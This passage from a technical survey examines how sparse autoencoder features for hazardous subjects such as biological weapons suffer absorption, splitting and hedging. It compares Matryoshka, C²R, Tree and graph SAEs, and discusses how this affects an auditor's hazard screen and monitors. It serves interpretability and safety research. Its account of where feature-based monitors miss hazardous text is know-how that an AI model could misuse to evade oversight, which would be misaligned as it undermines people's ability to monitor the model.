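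Similar work on models of proteins and genomes has the same difficulty. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained SAEs on RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how they fold. The SAEs had 12,288 features, about 80 of them active at a time. The dataset had 275 pairs, each with a hazardous protein and a harmless one of similar length. In block 12 of RFdiffusion3's 18 blocks, about 340 features had a statistically significant association with the hazardous proteins, compared with about 70 in block 6. The best single feature had a ROC AUC of 0.819. A feature can have such an association without representing hazard as such, for example if it detects a structure common among the toxins in the dataset.

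Yu and Olson also trained linear probes and tested them on proteins that were not closely related to those in the training set. In block 12, the probe scored 0.817 on SAE features and 0.763 on raw activations. But the dataset was small, and the score on SAE features ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 across the five test groups, so the difference could easily be chance. SAE features gave no clear gain in the two earlier blocks they tested. Adding a difference-of-means hazard direction to the activations during protein design did not change the hazard scores that a separate classifier gave the resulting proteins.

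*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) looks for similar features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, using a dictionary with 32,768 features. Because the study used the same data to select the features and to display them, it describes them as candidates that still need validation.

### Fragmented and composite hazards

A hazardous concept is *fragmented* if the model has one direction for it but the dictionary spreads that direction over several features. It is *composite* if the model has no such direction and represents the concept only through other concepts, each with its own direction. For example, a text about biological weapons might activate only the concepts of pathogens, weapons and intent to harm.

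The features of a composite concept can also align weakly with the hazard direction. Suppose hazardous texts express k perpendicular concepts at equal strength and harmless texts express none. The difference of means is then the sum of the k directions, and a feature for any one concept has an alignment of 1/√k. With 12 concepts, this is 0.29, so a screen with a threshold of 0.3 would miss all of them. Even a dictionary that represented every concept perfectly would not help, because there is no general direction for it to recover.

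The distinction matters for monitoring. If a concept is fragmented, a fragment that fires is evidence of the hazard. If it is composite, each feature also fires on many harmless texts, such as vaccine research or military history, and only the combination is a warning sign. The number of features and their alignments cannot distinguish the two cases, but a comparison of average activations could. In the simplest case, with two ingredients such as pathogens and weapons, it needs four sets of texts: about both as a single subject, about each one alone, and about neither. If μ is the average activation of a set, one can compute

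q = μ(both) − μ(pathogens only) − μ(weapons only) + μ(neither)

If the concept is composite, the contributions of the two ingredients cancel and q is close to zero. If the model also has a separate direction for biological weapons, q estimates that direction. Real activations do not add up perfectly, so one must compare the length of q with its length for harmless pairs of subjects. One should also compute q separately for several subtopics, because a shared direction should be similar for each. The next step is to measure how much each feature contributes along q on each hazardous text, with the following predictions.

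| Explanation | q | Features that contribute along q |
|---|---|---|
| Composite concept | close to zero | no consistent pattern |
| Splitting | clearly above the harmless baseline | a different narrow feature for each subtopic |
| Absorption | clearly above the harmless baseline | a general feature on most texts, and a narrow one where it is silent |

None of the studies above made this comparison, so one can only guess which explanation applies. The protein features look composite. The four leading ones fired on toxins from a snake, a plant and a mosquito and on a protein from the monkeypox virus. These proteins do harm in different ways, and a model trained on protein structure has no obvious reason to represent them with a common direction. The three-feature decision tree also suggests a composite concept, although it predicts whether a request is harmful, which is more complicated than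 identifying the request's subject. The features for biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet look more like splitting, since several of them have nearly the same description. Yeon and colleagues argue that an SAE can fragment a coherent concept, but they do not test whether the model had a single direction for safety.

### Absorption on a hazardous concept

No published study appears to have measured absorption directly on a hazardous concept. *SAEBench* (2025) tests hazardous biology by measuring how far suppressing features lowers accuracy on WMDP-Bio while leaving general knowledge almost intact. Its absorption test uses the first letters of words, according to *AbsTopK* (2025). A dictionary's scores on the two tests therefore do not show whether its biology features have gaps.

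More recent methods could be applied to hazards with little change. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use families of everyday concepts, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, and compare them with randomly assembled groups to check that the result depends on a real hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, by a different group, shows that absorption can be measured without a probe. Zhang and colleagues need only the features' activations and labels for the parent and child concepts. For a hazard, this would require texts labelled by both general subject and subtopic. The virology and general biology texts in *CRISP* are labelled only by general subject, so they could show that a general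 feature misses some texts, but not which subtopic those texts share.

Weng and colleagues report the closest thing to a sign of absorption on a sensitive subject. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and recorded the activations of three features that respond to adult content. The activations generally matched how confidently the model identified a site as pornographic, but for one site the model was highly confident even though the features barely fired. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on features they did not observe, or that it may associate this site only weakly with explicit content.

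A narrow feature for that site could have absorbed the general concept, just as the "short" feature absorbed "starts with S". To test this, one could repeat the ablation of "short" with a direction that separates pornographic sites from ordinary ones. If a single site-specific feature supplied most of that direction, and the model's answer depended on it, that would be good evidence of absorption. If no feature supplied it, the information might be in the SAE's residual or in a layer that Weng and colleagues did not examine.

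## Matryoshka dictionaries that keep general and specific features

Large ordinary dictionaries tend to lose general features or leave gaps in them, while small ones lack specific features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to keep both kinds. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is one dictionary with several smaller ones inside it. Each smaller dictionary must rebuild the activation using only its own features. If this worked for a hazardous subject, the screen could flag a single general feature that fires on every special case.

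### Nested sizes and a summed loss

The main experiment used a dictionary with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. Training on a batch of tokens has three steps:

1. The encoder computes the feature activations, and BatchTopK sets most of them to zero. With B tokens in the batch, BatchTopK keeps the B × K largest activations in the whole batch, so some tokens get more than K active features and others fewer.
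2. The decoder rebuilds each activation five times. It uses only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
3. The loss adds up the five squared errors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Another small loss term revives features that have stopped firing. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

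A feature among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one after number 30,720 contributes only to the last. Training therefore favors filling the early positions with features that reduce the error on many texts. These are usually general, so general features tend to come first without anyone having to label features as general or specific.

### Why narrow features cannot take over

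Chanin and colleagues' proof about absorption shows how the extra terms discourage it. Suppose the parent feature is in the smallest dictionary and the child feature is only in the largest. A text that expresses both concepts has activation p + c. If a share δ of the parent direction has moved into the child feature, the parent feature fires at 1 − δ. The full dictionary still rebuilds the activation exactly, but the smallest one lacks the child feature and rebuilds only (1 − δ)p. Its squared error is 1 + δ², which is lowest when nothing has been absorbed.

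With an L1 penalty of strength λ on both of these dictionaries, the part of the loss that depends on δ is

δ² − 2λδ

for each such text. The minimum is at δ = λ, so a penalty of 0.1 would leave a tenth of the parent direction absorbed. In an ordinary SAE, the same penalty leads to complete absorption. BatchTopK has no λ, but absorption still frees one of the limited number of active features for other content. In a Matryoshka SAE, this saving comes at the cost of a larger error in every nested dictionary that has the parent feature but not the child.

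The calculation assumes that the smallest dictionary has a feature along the parent's own direction. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues try to derive this for a smallest dictionary with one feature, but find that they need an additional assumption, because the average activation in their model contains a part of every child as well as the parent, so the best single feature could be a mixture. If the parent feature does have the right direction, adding a separate feature for a child's specific part, of length α, lowers the loss whenever α² exceeds the penalty λ for an active feature. The general feature then stays active even in a text about one narrow subject, where an ordinary SAE would use only the narrow feature.

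Some pressure towards absorption remains, because training also adjusts the early features to reduce the larger dictionaries' errors. Bussmann and colleagues tried blocking this influence. Absorption fell further at low L0, but the SAE did worse on several other tests, and they dropped the idea.

### A toy tree and the names Lily and Sue

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree, where each concept could be present only if its parent was. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 features each, drawing new nested sizes for the Matryoshka SAE at random for every batch. In the ordinary SAE, a parent feature stopped firing when one of its children was present, but in the Matryoshka SAE it kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions were also close to the true ones, with slight overlaps.

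The researchers then studied a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest match no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features and the same average sparsity also had a feature for each name, but its female-words feature still fired on those names. The researchers picked this single example to illustrate the effect, but it is closer to a hazardous subject than spelling is, since the general concept is based on meaning.

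### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values from 20 to 320, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared them with six other kinds of SAE trained on the same data in the same order. The results for the first-letter tests and reconstruction at an L0 of 40 were as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
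| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Splitting and absorption use a limited number of active features efficiently, so an SAE that avoids them should reconstruct slightly worse. The difference may matter little in practice, because at higher L0 values the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions as from those of the other SAEs. The absorption rate does not count partial (or "soft") absorption.

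The advantage also grows with dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, averaging over three L0 values. Nearly all the Matryoshka SAEs' scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs' scores often got worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also reports that absorption in SAEBench generally worsens with width, except in Matryoshka SAEs. With an ordinary SAE, an auditor must choose between a small dictionary with fewer gaps and a large one that covers more subjects. Matryoshka training largely removes this tradeoff, at least for first letters.

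Two further tests matter to an auditor who wants to suppress a subject. In one, the researchers removed the features for one class of text and measured the effect on probes for that class and for others. In the other, they removed the features for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better on both tests than all six alternatives, which suggests that their features for one concept are less mixed with other concepts.

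The decoder directions also overlap less in a Matryoshka SAE. In a separate pair of dictionaries with 36,864 features, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's decoder directions and 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's. However, narrow features that contain less of the general direction are also less aligned with the hazard direction, which makes them harder for the screen to find. This matters only if the general feature fails to fire on some of the special cases that the narrow features cover.

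Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. Three nested dictionaries gave better reconstruction but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption but considerably worse reconstruction and interpretability.

Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs at low L0, and slightly worse at high L0, on models trained to play chess or Othello, where the researchers know which concepts the SAE should find. Bussmann and colleagues give these results less weight because the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of its capacity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same features across training runs. An auditor who finds a general hazard feature in one Matryoshka SAE can't assume that a retrained one will have it.

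### Feature hedging

The most serious objection is that the inner dictionaries are small, and small dictionaries mix correlated concepts, a problem called hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 features, which is in the range where ordinary SAEs showed the most hedging.

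How much of a second concept gets mixed in depends on how often it accompanies the first. Take an SAE with one feature, and suppose the child is present in a fraction q of the parent's occurrences. If the feature's direction is p + tc, the squared error is lowest when

qt² + (1 − q)t − q = 0

| Child present in | Amount of child mixed in (t) |
|---|---|
| 5% of the parent's occurrences | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
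| 50% | 0.62 |

The middle row agrees with Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment.

Hedging also occurs when either concept can appear alone. In one toy model, the second concept was present in 20% of activations with the first and 10% of those without it. The feature for the first concept took on some of the second, although a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. BatchTopK SAEs have no such penalty, and on Gemma 2 2B they showed more hedging than L1 SAEs. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, the feature took on a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty did not help.

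Hedging also appears in individual features of a real model. Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features and continued training. The new feature fired on style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose direction lost the largest component along the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to style sheets and other files. The old feature's direction had apparently contained some of the more specific style sheet concept.

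The same could happen with biology. Suppose an inner dictionary has a general feature for biological weapons but none for four harmless subjects that often appear in the same texts, such as infectious disease, vaccines, laboratory work and public health. If the hazard feature contains a quarter as much of each subject as of the hazard, and all the directions are perpendicular, its alignment with the hazard direction is

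1 / √(1 + 4 × 0.25²) = 0.89

The screen would flag the feature and show no problem with it. But hedging changes the encoder in the same way as the decoder, so an article that covers all four harmless subjects would give the feature an input of 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as a text that expresses only the hazard. A monitor based on this feature would raise false alarms on ordinary public-health writing. Larger dictionaries should have separate features for the four subjects, but the general feature must also work in the smaller dictionaries, which lack those features.

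Chanin and colleagues propose balancing absorption against hedging by multiplying each nested dictionary's loss by a weight. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent feature's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so the right weights could cancel both. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect features. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, no single weight suited all of them. At the best compromise, the parent feature still contained some of the most common child, and the rarest child had still absorbed some of the parent. By analogy, a general feature for a hazard would be most likely to keep failing to fire on rare special cases.

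On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each nested dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest of five had a weight of 0.32. This did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and the removal of single classes, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights for the inner dictionaries worked better on the test with misleading cues, and they do not know why. Bussmann and colleagues had tried much smaller inner weights, in proportion to the number of features each size adds, and found more absorption. Reducing the inner weights somewhat seems to help, but the best amount probably depends on the concept.

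### Rare subjects in the outer dictionaries

The nested losses protect a general feature only if it belongs to a smaller dictionary than its special cases. First-letter features easily meet this condition because every word has a first letter, but a general feature for a rare hazardous subject may not.

Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule comes from ordinary SAEs on a different model, so it is only a rough guide here. It suggests that a concept must appear about once in 2,000 tokens to get a feature in a dictionary of 2,048, and about once in 30,000 tokens for a dictionary of 30,720. Biological weapons surely appear much less often than either in general text. If the SAE has a general feature for them at all, it would probably be among the last 34,816 features, along with the features for its special cases.

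Features outside the smaller dictionaries contribute only to the full reconstruction. They are trained as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so a narrow feature among them can absorb a general one with no added penalty. In the smaller dictionaries, the hazard might appear only as a small component of a biology feature. If one biology text in a thousand were about weapons, the formula for hedging would give t ≈ 0.001, far too little for any screen to detect.

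An auditor training a dictionary could add text on biology and weapons to the training data, as Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did for their classifiers. This would make the general subject common enough for an inner dictionary to learn. But it would also make the harmless companion subjects more common, and hedging could get worse if those subjects did not get their own features at the same level. No one appears to have tried this with a Matryoshka SAE.

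### Penalising features that point the same way

Other remedies do not order the features. Absorption makes the parent and child features point in similar directions even when the concepts are perpendicular, so a penalty on similar decoder directions should discourage it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise high cosine similarity between pairs of features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a similar penalty to a TopK SAE, to make it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises a feature when a few shared directions can rebuild it, as in the Einstein example. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a penalty that separates the top-level features with a reconstruction loss for the top level alone. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, let a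 child feature fire only when its parent does.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how strongly similar features fire. For each feature, the method finds the other feature with the most similar decoder direction. It treats each feature's activations across the batch as a vector, adds the lengths of the two vectors, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the two decoder directions.

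The table compares no absorption, one-third absorption and complete absorption for 25 texts that express a parent concept, 5 of which also express its child. The decoder columns have length 1.

| Share of the parent absorbed | L1 penalty | Sum of the two lengths | Squared cosine | C²R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.82 |

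The L1 penalty favours complete absorption. The sum of lengths penalises this, but on its own it would favour partial absorption. Multiplying by the squared cosine removes that incentive, because separate features then add no penalty.

Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of lengths discourages absorption under a certain condition. That condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked, and the remaining pairs had little absorption.

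They compared the methods in dictionaries with an L0 of 100. The first two columns below are averages over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last two are absorption rates from layer 20 of two larger models.

| Method | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Average highest cosine, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
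| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on Gemma and Llama. The comparison on Qwen3 is not very informative because even the ordinary SAE had almost no absorption there. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it preserves reconstruction quality. But on their measure of how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, C²R scored 0.963 on Gemma and the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.960, so an auditor who mainly wants a general feature without gaps would lose little by choosing the Matryoshka SAE. The 95% intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap on Gemma, so C²R's benefit over a plain orthogonality penalty is uncertain.

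A penalty on similarity could also separate features that ought to be similar. If a model represents chemical and biological weapons along overlapping directions, the penalty would push the two features apart and distort both. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk for distinct features with moderately similar directions.

Rare concepts are a problem here too, because the C²R penalty depends on activations within a batch of 2,048 tokens, and most batches would contain nothing about a rare hazard. To check whether rarity makes absorption worse, Jin and colleagues compared absorption rates across letters in a BatchTopK SAE. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters. This is mildly reassuring, but words that begin with Q are far more common than texts on biological weapons.

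### Gemma Scope 2 and the hazard screen

An auditor can already use Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public set of dictionaries trained in this way. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the SAEs use a version of the Matryoshka loss because it has a record of reducing absorption. Unlike Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, which use BatchTopK, these use JumpReLU with a penalty that steers the number of active features towards a target. A second penalty removes features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. This should not affect a hazard feature, which would fire far less often. For finding features related to a behaviour, the announcement recommends a width of about 262,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60.

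The absorption rate of 0.05 from the Gemma 2 experiment may not apply to these dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, firing frequency and interpretability, but not absorption. They list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. The release also has no matching SAEs trained without the nested loss, so users cannot isolate the effect of that loss. The recommended L0 is well below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for two other models, so some features may mix concepts.

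Matryoshka dictionaries mainly help the screen by making it more likely that a general hazard feature exists and fires on its special cases. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from tests on first letters, which are easy to label and present in every word. A hazardous subject is rare, has looser boundaries and shares much of its vocabulary with legitimate science. A flagged feature in Gemma Scope 2 could therefore still miss some hazardous text or fire on harmless biology.

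The feature's position in the dictionary partly indicates which problem to expect. The nested losses protect an early feature from absorption, but it is more exposed to hedging, so the auditor should look first for false alarms on related harmless subjects. A feature in the outermost group has no such protection from absorption by its neighbours, so missed special cases are the greater concern. McDougall and colleagues do not list the nested sizes among their training settings, but an auditor may be able to estimate them by plotting firing frequency against position. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, early features fired more often than later ones, and the groups formed distinct patterns in such a plot.

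## Finding which features belong to one family

If a dictionary has no single feature that fully covers a hazardous subject, an auditor could still monitor the subject through a feature family, the set of all features that express some part of it. Training an ordinary SAE doesn't identify these families, so the auditor has to work out afterward which features belong together.

### Similar directions and shared firing

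Researchers group features in three main ways. Decoder similarity links features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. Co-activation links features that often fire on the same tokens. Conditional activation links a parent feature to a child feature if the parent fires whenever the child does.

Decoder similarity works poorly for grouping fragments with strong specific content. If two fragments have decoders along p + αr₁ and p + αr₂, they share only the parent direction p, and the cosine between them is 1/(1 + α²), the square of each fragment's cosine with p. This is 0.5 at α = 1 but 0.015 at α = 8, no larger than the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma 2 2B. The parent feature is easier to find from a fragment, since their cosine is 0.12 at α = 8, but after full splitting there is no parent feature.

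Co-activation can miss features that belong to the same family, because two narrow features for one subject usually concern different special cases and seldom fire on the same token. In the Tree SAEs of Cao and colleagues, features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time.

A parent concept is present whenever its child concept is, so conditional activation should link their features, but absorption stops the parent feature from firing exactly where the child feature fires. Chanin and colleagues' toy models, in which the parent and child concepts have perpendicular directions, show how this changes the evidence that two features belong to one family.

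| | Cosine between the two decoders | Parent feature fires when the child feature does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 0 | always |
| Partial absorption | 0.62 | usually |
| Complete absorption | 0.71 | never |

Decoder similarity misses the separate features, and conditional activation misses the absorbed ones. An auditor who required both would accept only the middle row, so either one should be enough to link two features.

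Both also assume that the family has a parent feature. Peng and colleagues describe medium-sized dictionaries in which only combined features remain. A search for parents in these dictionaries would find nothing, even though every member of the family is present.

### Why a parent must also share the child's meaning

Cao and colleagues call the conditional criterion activation coverage. For a candidate parent p and child c, it is

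coverage(p, c) = tokens on which both fire / tokens on which c fires

and the pair qualifies if this exceeds a chosen threshold. They found that unrelated features can qualify too. One feature fired on 20% of tokens, with no pattern that a person could interpret, and its decoder lay close to the direction in which the activations vary most. By coverage, it was a perfect parent of most of the interpretable features in the dictionary.

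Weak activations, as well as a high firing rate, can produce false parents, because the formula counts any activation above zero. Another feature fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Of the three features that had high coverage with it, two fired on narrower expressions of time, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature also fired on those political words, but only weakly.

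To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child feature fires, and take its direction d* as the child concept's true direction. The score is the smaller of two inner products:

min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p)

Here d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both features help rebuild the child concept. The time feature's inner product was low for the political feature, so the pair failed.

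The reconstruction condition isn't enough on its own either. One of the time feature's real children fires on "Monday", but its probe aligned slightly better with a feature for number prefixes, such as "Mon" and "Poly", than with the time feature, so choosing by score alone would have given the wrong parent.

Absorption affects the reconstruction score less than it affects coverage, because the score does not depend on whether the parent fires. In the four-concept toy model, with the difference of means as the probe direction, the score is 0.62 both for separate features and after complete absorption. Logistic regression would give the parent a lower score, since it tilts the probe towards whatever distinguishes the child. Cao and colleagues require both conditions, so an absorbed pair still fails on coverage.

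### A dictionary with a built-in tree

Their Tree SAE builds the two conditions into training. Each feature has a fixed layer and an assigned parent in an earlier layer, and a gate sets the feature to zero unless its parent is active:

f*ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) if the parent of feature i fires on x, and 0 otherwise

The gate makes coverage equal to 1 for every assigned pair, except that features attached directly to the root of the tree have no gate. The gate's effect may explain some of the dense feature's perfect scores, since a feature that fires on 20% of tokens would have a coverage of only about 0.2 with unrelated features by chance.

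As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss sums the errors of nested reconstructions, here one for each layer of the tree. If the loss measured only the full reconstruction's error, a child could reconstruct its concept by itself while an unrelated parent stayed active. Cao and colleagues find that, in a simplified case with one parent and one child, the extra terms pull the parent's direction towards the child's concept.

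Every few thousand training steps, the algorithm also takes children that have stopped firing and moves them to parents with a large accumulated error. Only features that fire at least once in 50,000 tokens can receive children this way. A general feature for a rare hazard could easily fire less often than that, and its special cases would then have to go elsewhere in the tree.

A child cannot fire without its assigned parent, so it cannot completely absorb that parent. But a feature in another branch can still absorb the parent, and the gate lets the child fire even when the parent is barely active.

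Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with 24,576 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. On the first-letter tests, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of splitting and absorption, and both did much better than ordinary TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than the other two. With 6,144 features, Tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but the difference disappeared at 49,152.

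Cao and colleagues tested the families by sampling 100 parent features from each SAE and training a probe for each candidate child. A pair passed if both features' decoders were among the five closest to the probe direction. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other SAEs, although the test measures a property that Tree SAE training encourages. The parents also came from the half of the dictionary that fires most often, so the result provides little evidence about rare subjects. Some pairs in the tree still failed the reconstruction condition.

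### Mostly two-level hierarchies

A comparison on images gives a less encouraging picture of learned hierarchies. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on activations from three models that process images. Besides TopK SAEs, they tested:

- Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries, as in Bussmann and colleagues' work
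- Matryoshka SAEs with nested sparsity levels, which must rebuild the input from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on
- EWG-SAEs, which apply different sparsity penalties to different groups of features
- H-SAEs, in which each of 361 top-level features has its own small SAE with 16 child features
- matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next

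Only the H-SAE has explicit families. For the others, Grandien and colleagues built a hierarchy from activations on 500,000 images. They linked a parent feature to a child feature if at least 90% of the child's total activation came from images on which the parent also fired. They dropped features that fired on fewer than 20 images, features whose children made up more than 5% of the dictionary, and small isolated groups. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

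| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features below the second level |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Most of these hierarchies have only two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, which had deeper families, such as one that went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. But about 1,700 of its features fired on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so some of its depth may come from near-duplicate features.

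The H-SAE shows the risk of imposing a structure. Its child features fired consistently with their parents, as the design requires, but were usually less coherent than the parents. For example, the children of a parent feature for kitchens and living rooms had no clear connection to either.

Matching pursuit should suit hierarchies. Once the SAE has subtracted a general feature, the remainder no longer contains that feature's direction, so a later feature needs to add only what is specific. The method gave the lowest reconstruction error on CLIP, but its features fired together so rarely that no pair passed the 90% threshold. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, it had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE.

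Even a coherent family may not match the subject an auditor has in mind. One parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for several of them. A family of features for biological weapons might similarly include figurative uses of words such as "viral".

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also measured how the strengths of parent and child features vary together, using three scores:

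- **Activation implication** is the share of inputs with an active child on which the parent is also active. It is the same quantity as coverage.
- **Activation dominance** is the share of inputs with both active on which the parent is at least as strong as the child.
- **Conditional correlation** is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, over inputs with at least one active child.

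The 90% threshold guarantees a high implication score and excludes completely absorbed pairs, so the other two scores describe only the remaining families. Both scores were low in ordinary TopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did better overall, but every kind of SAE that produced a hierarchy on CLIP had many families with a negative conditional correlation. In those families, the general parent feature weakened as the specific child feature strengthened, which is soft absorption. It occurred even in H-SAEs, where the parent is always active whenever the child is.

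A short calculation shows where the negative correlation comes from. Suppose the parent and child concepts have strengths z_p and z_c, and the child feature adds δ of the parent direction for each unit of the child. For an exact reconstruction, the parent feature must then fire at

z_p − δz_c

The correlation is negative if z_p rises, on average, by less than δ for each unit of z_c, so a positive correlation does not rule out soft absorption. For example, if z_p rises by 0.8 per unit and δ is 0.3, the two features still rise together, even though the parent feature is too weak on every text that contains the child.

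Activation dominance is harder to interpret. If separate features represent p and r in a text with the activation p + 8r, the parent feature fires at 1 and the child at 8. The dominance score is then zero even though no absorption has occurred. Grandien and colleagues also give a harmless example, in which a model is more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg is a chicken's.

These results come from images, and a language model's features may behave differently. If they behave similarly, a monitor with a fixed threshold on the general hazard feature would be least reliable on texts that express a special case most strongly. Soft absorption still leaves the parent feature active, so conditional activation can link it to the special-case feature.

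### Measuring a known family

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues start from families of words instead of features. From the model's activations, they compute a direction for a WordNet category, such as fruit, and one for each of its members. They then score how closely each direction matches the decoder directions in the dictionary. For a family with K members, the measurement is

gap = parent's score − average of the K members' scores

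A large gap means that the dictionary represents the category better than its members. The formula for when one shared feature is more efficient than several specific ones predicts which families have larger gaps. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, the gap fell as the predicted threshold for using the shared feature rose, with a rank correlation of −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11 after adjusting for family size. On new families, with all choices fixed in advance, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. These correlations did not appear in families with randomly assigned members.

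Zhang and colleagues made several choices to reach this result. They used the family's average direction in layer 6 but the main direction of variation in layer 11. Their preregistered measure was how often the same feature was the most active one for all members of a family. It had a correlation of +0.41, whereas they had predicted −0.6 or lower. The main reason was family size, since any one feature has a chance of about 1/K of being the top feature for a given member. Any family score therefore needs to be compared with scores for random families of the same size.

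Zhang and colleagues use the term "parent absorption" for the coding of several children by their shared direction. This would leave a well-aligned general feature for the hazard screen to flag, whereas the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe produces weakly aligned features that the screen misses.

An auditor could apply the same measurement to a hazardous subject and a list of its subtopics. But someone has to supply the list, so the method can check a known family but not discover unexpected members.

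### Concepts with several parents

A tree allows each feature only one parent. If a technique is used in both medicine and weapons and the tree puts it under medicine, an auditor who reads only the weapons branch will not see it. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train an adaptive graph SAE, in which a feature can have zero to three parents.

Their method judges a set of parents as a whole, because adding one plausible parent at a time can produce a set with redundant members. To qualify, a set must meet four conditions:

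1. All the parents fire together on at least 40% of the tokens on which the child fires.
2. The sum of the parents' contributions resembles the child's contribution in direction and strength.
3. The set matches the child better than any smaller set drawn from it, and better than other sets of the same size.
4. Adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction, so the child is not merely a copy.

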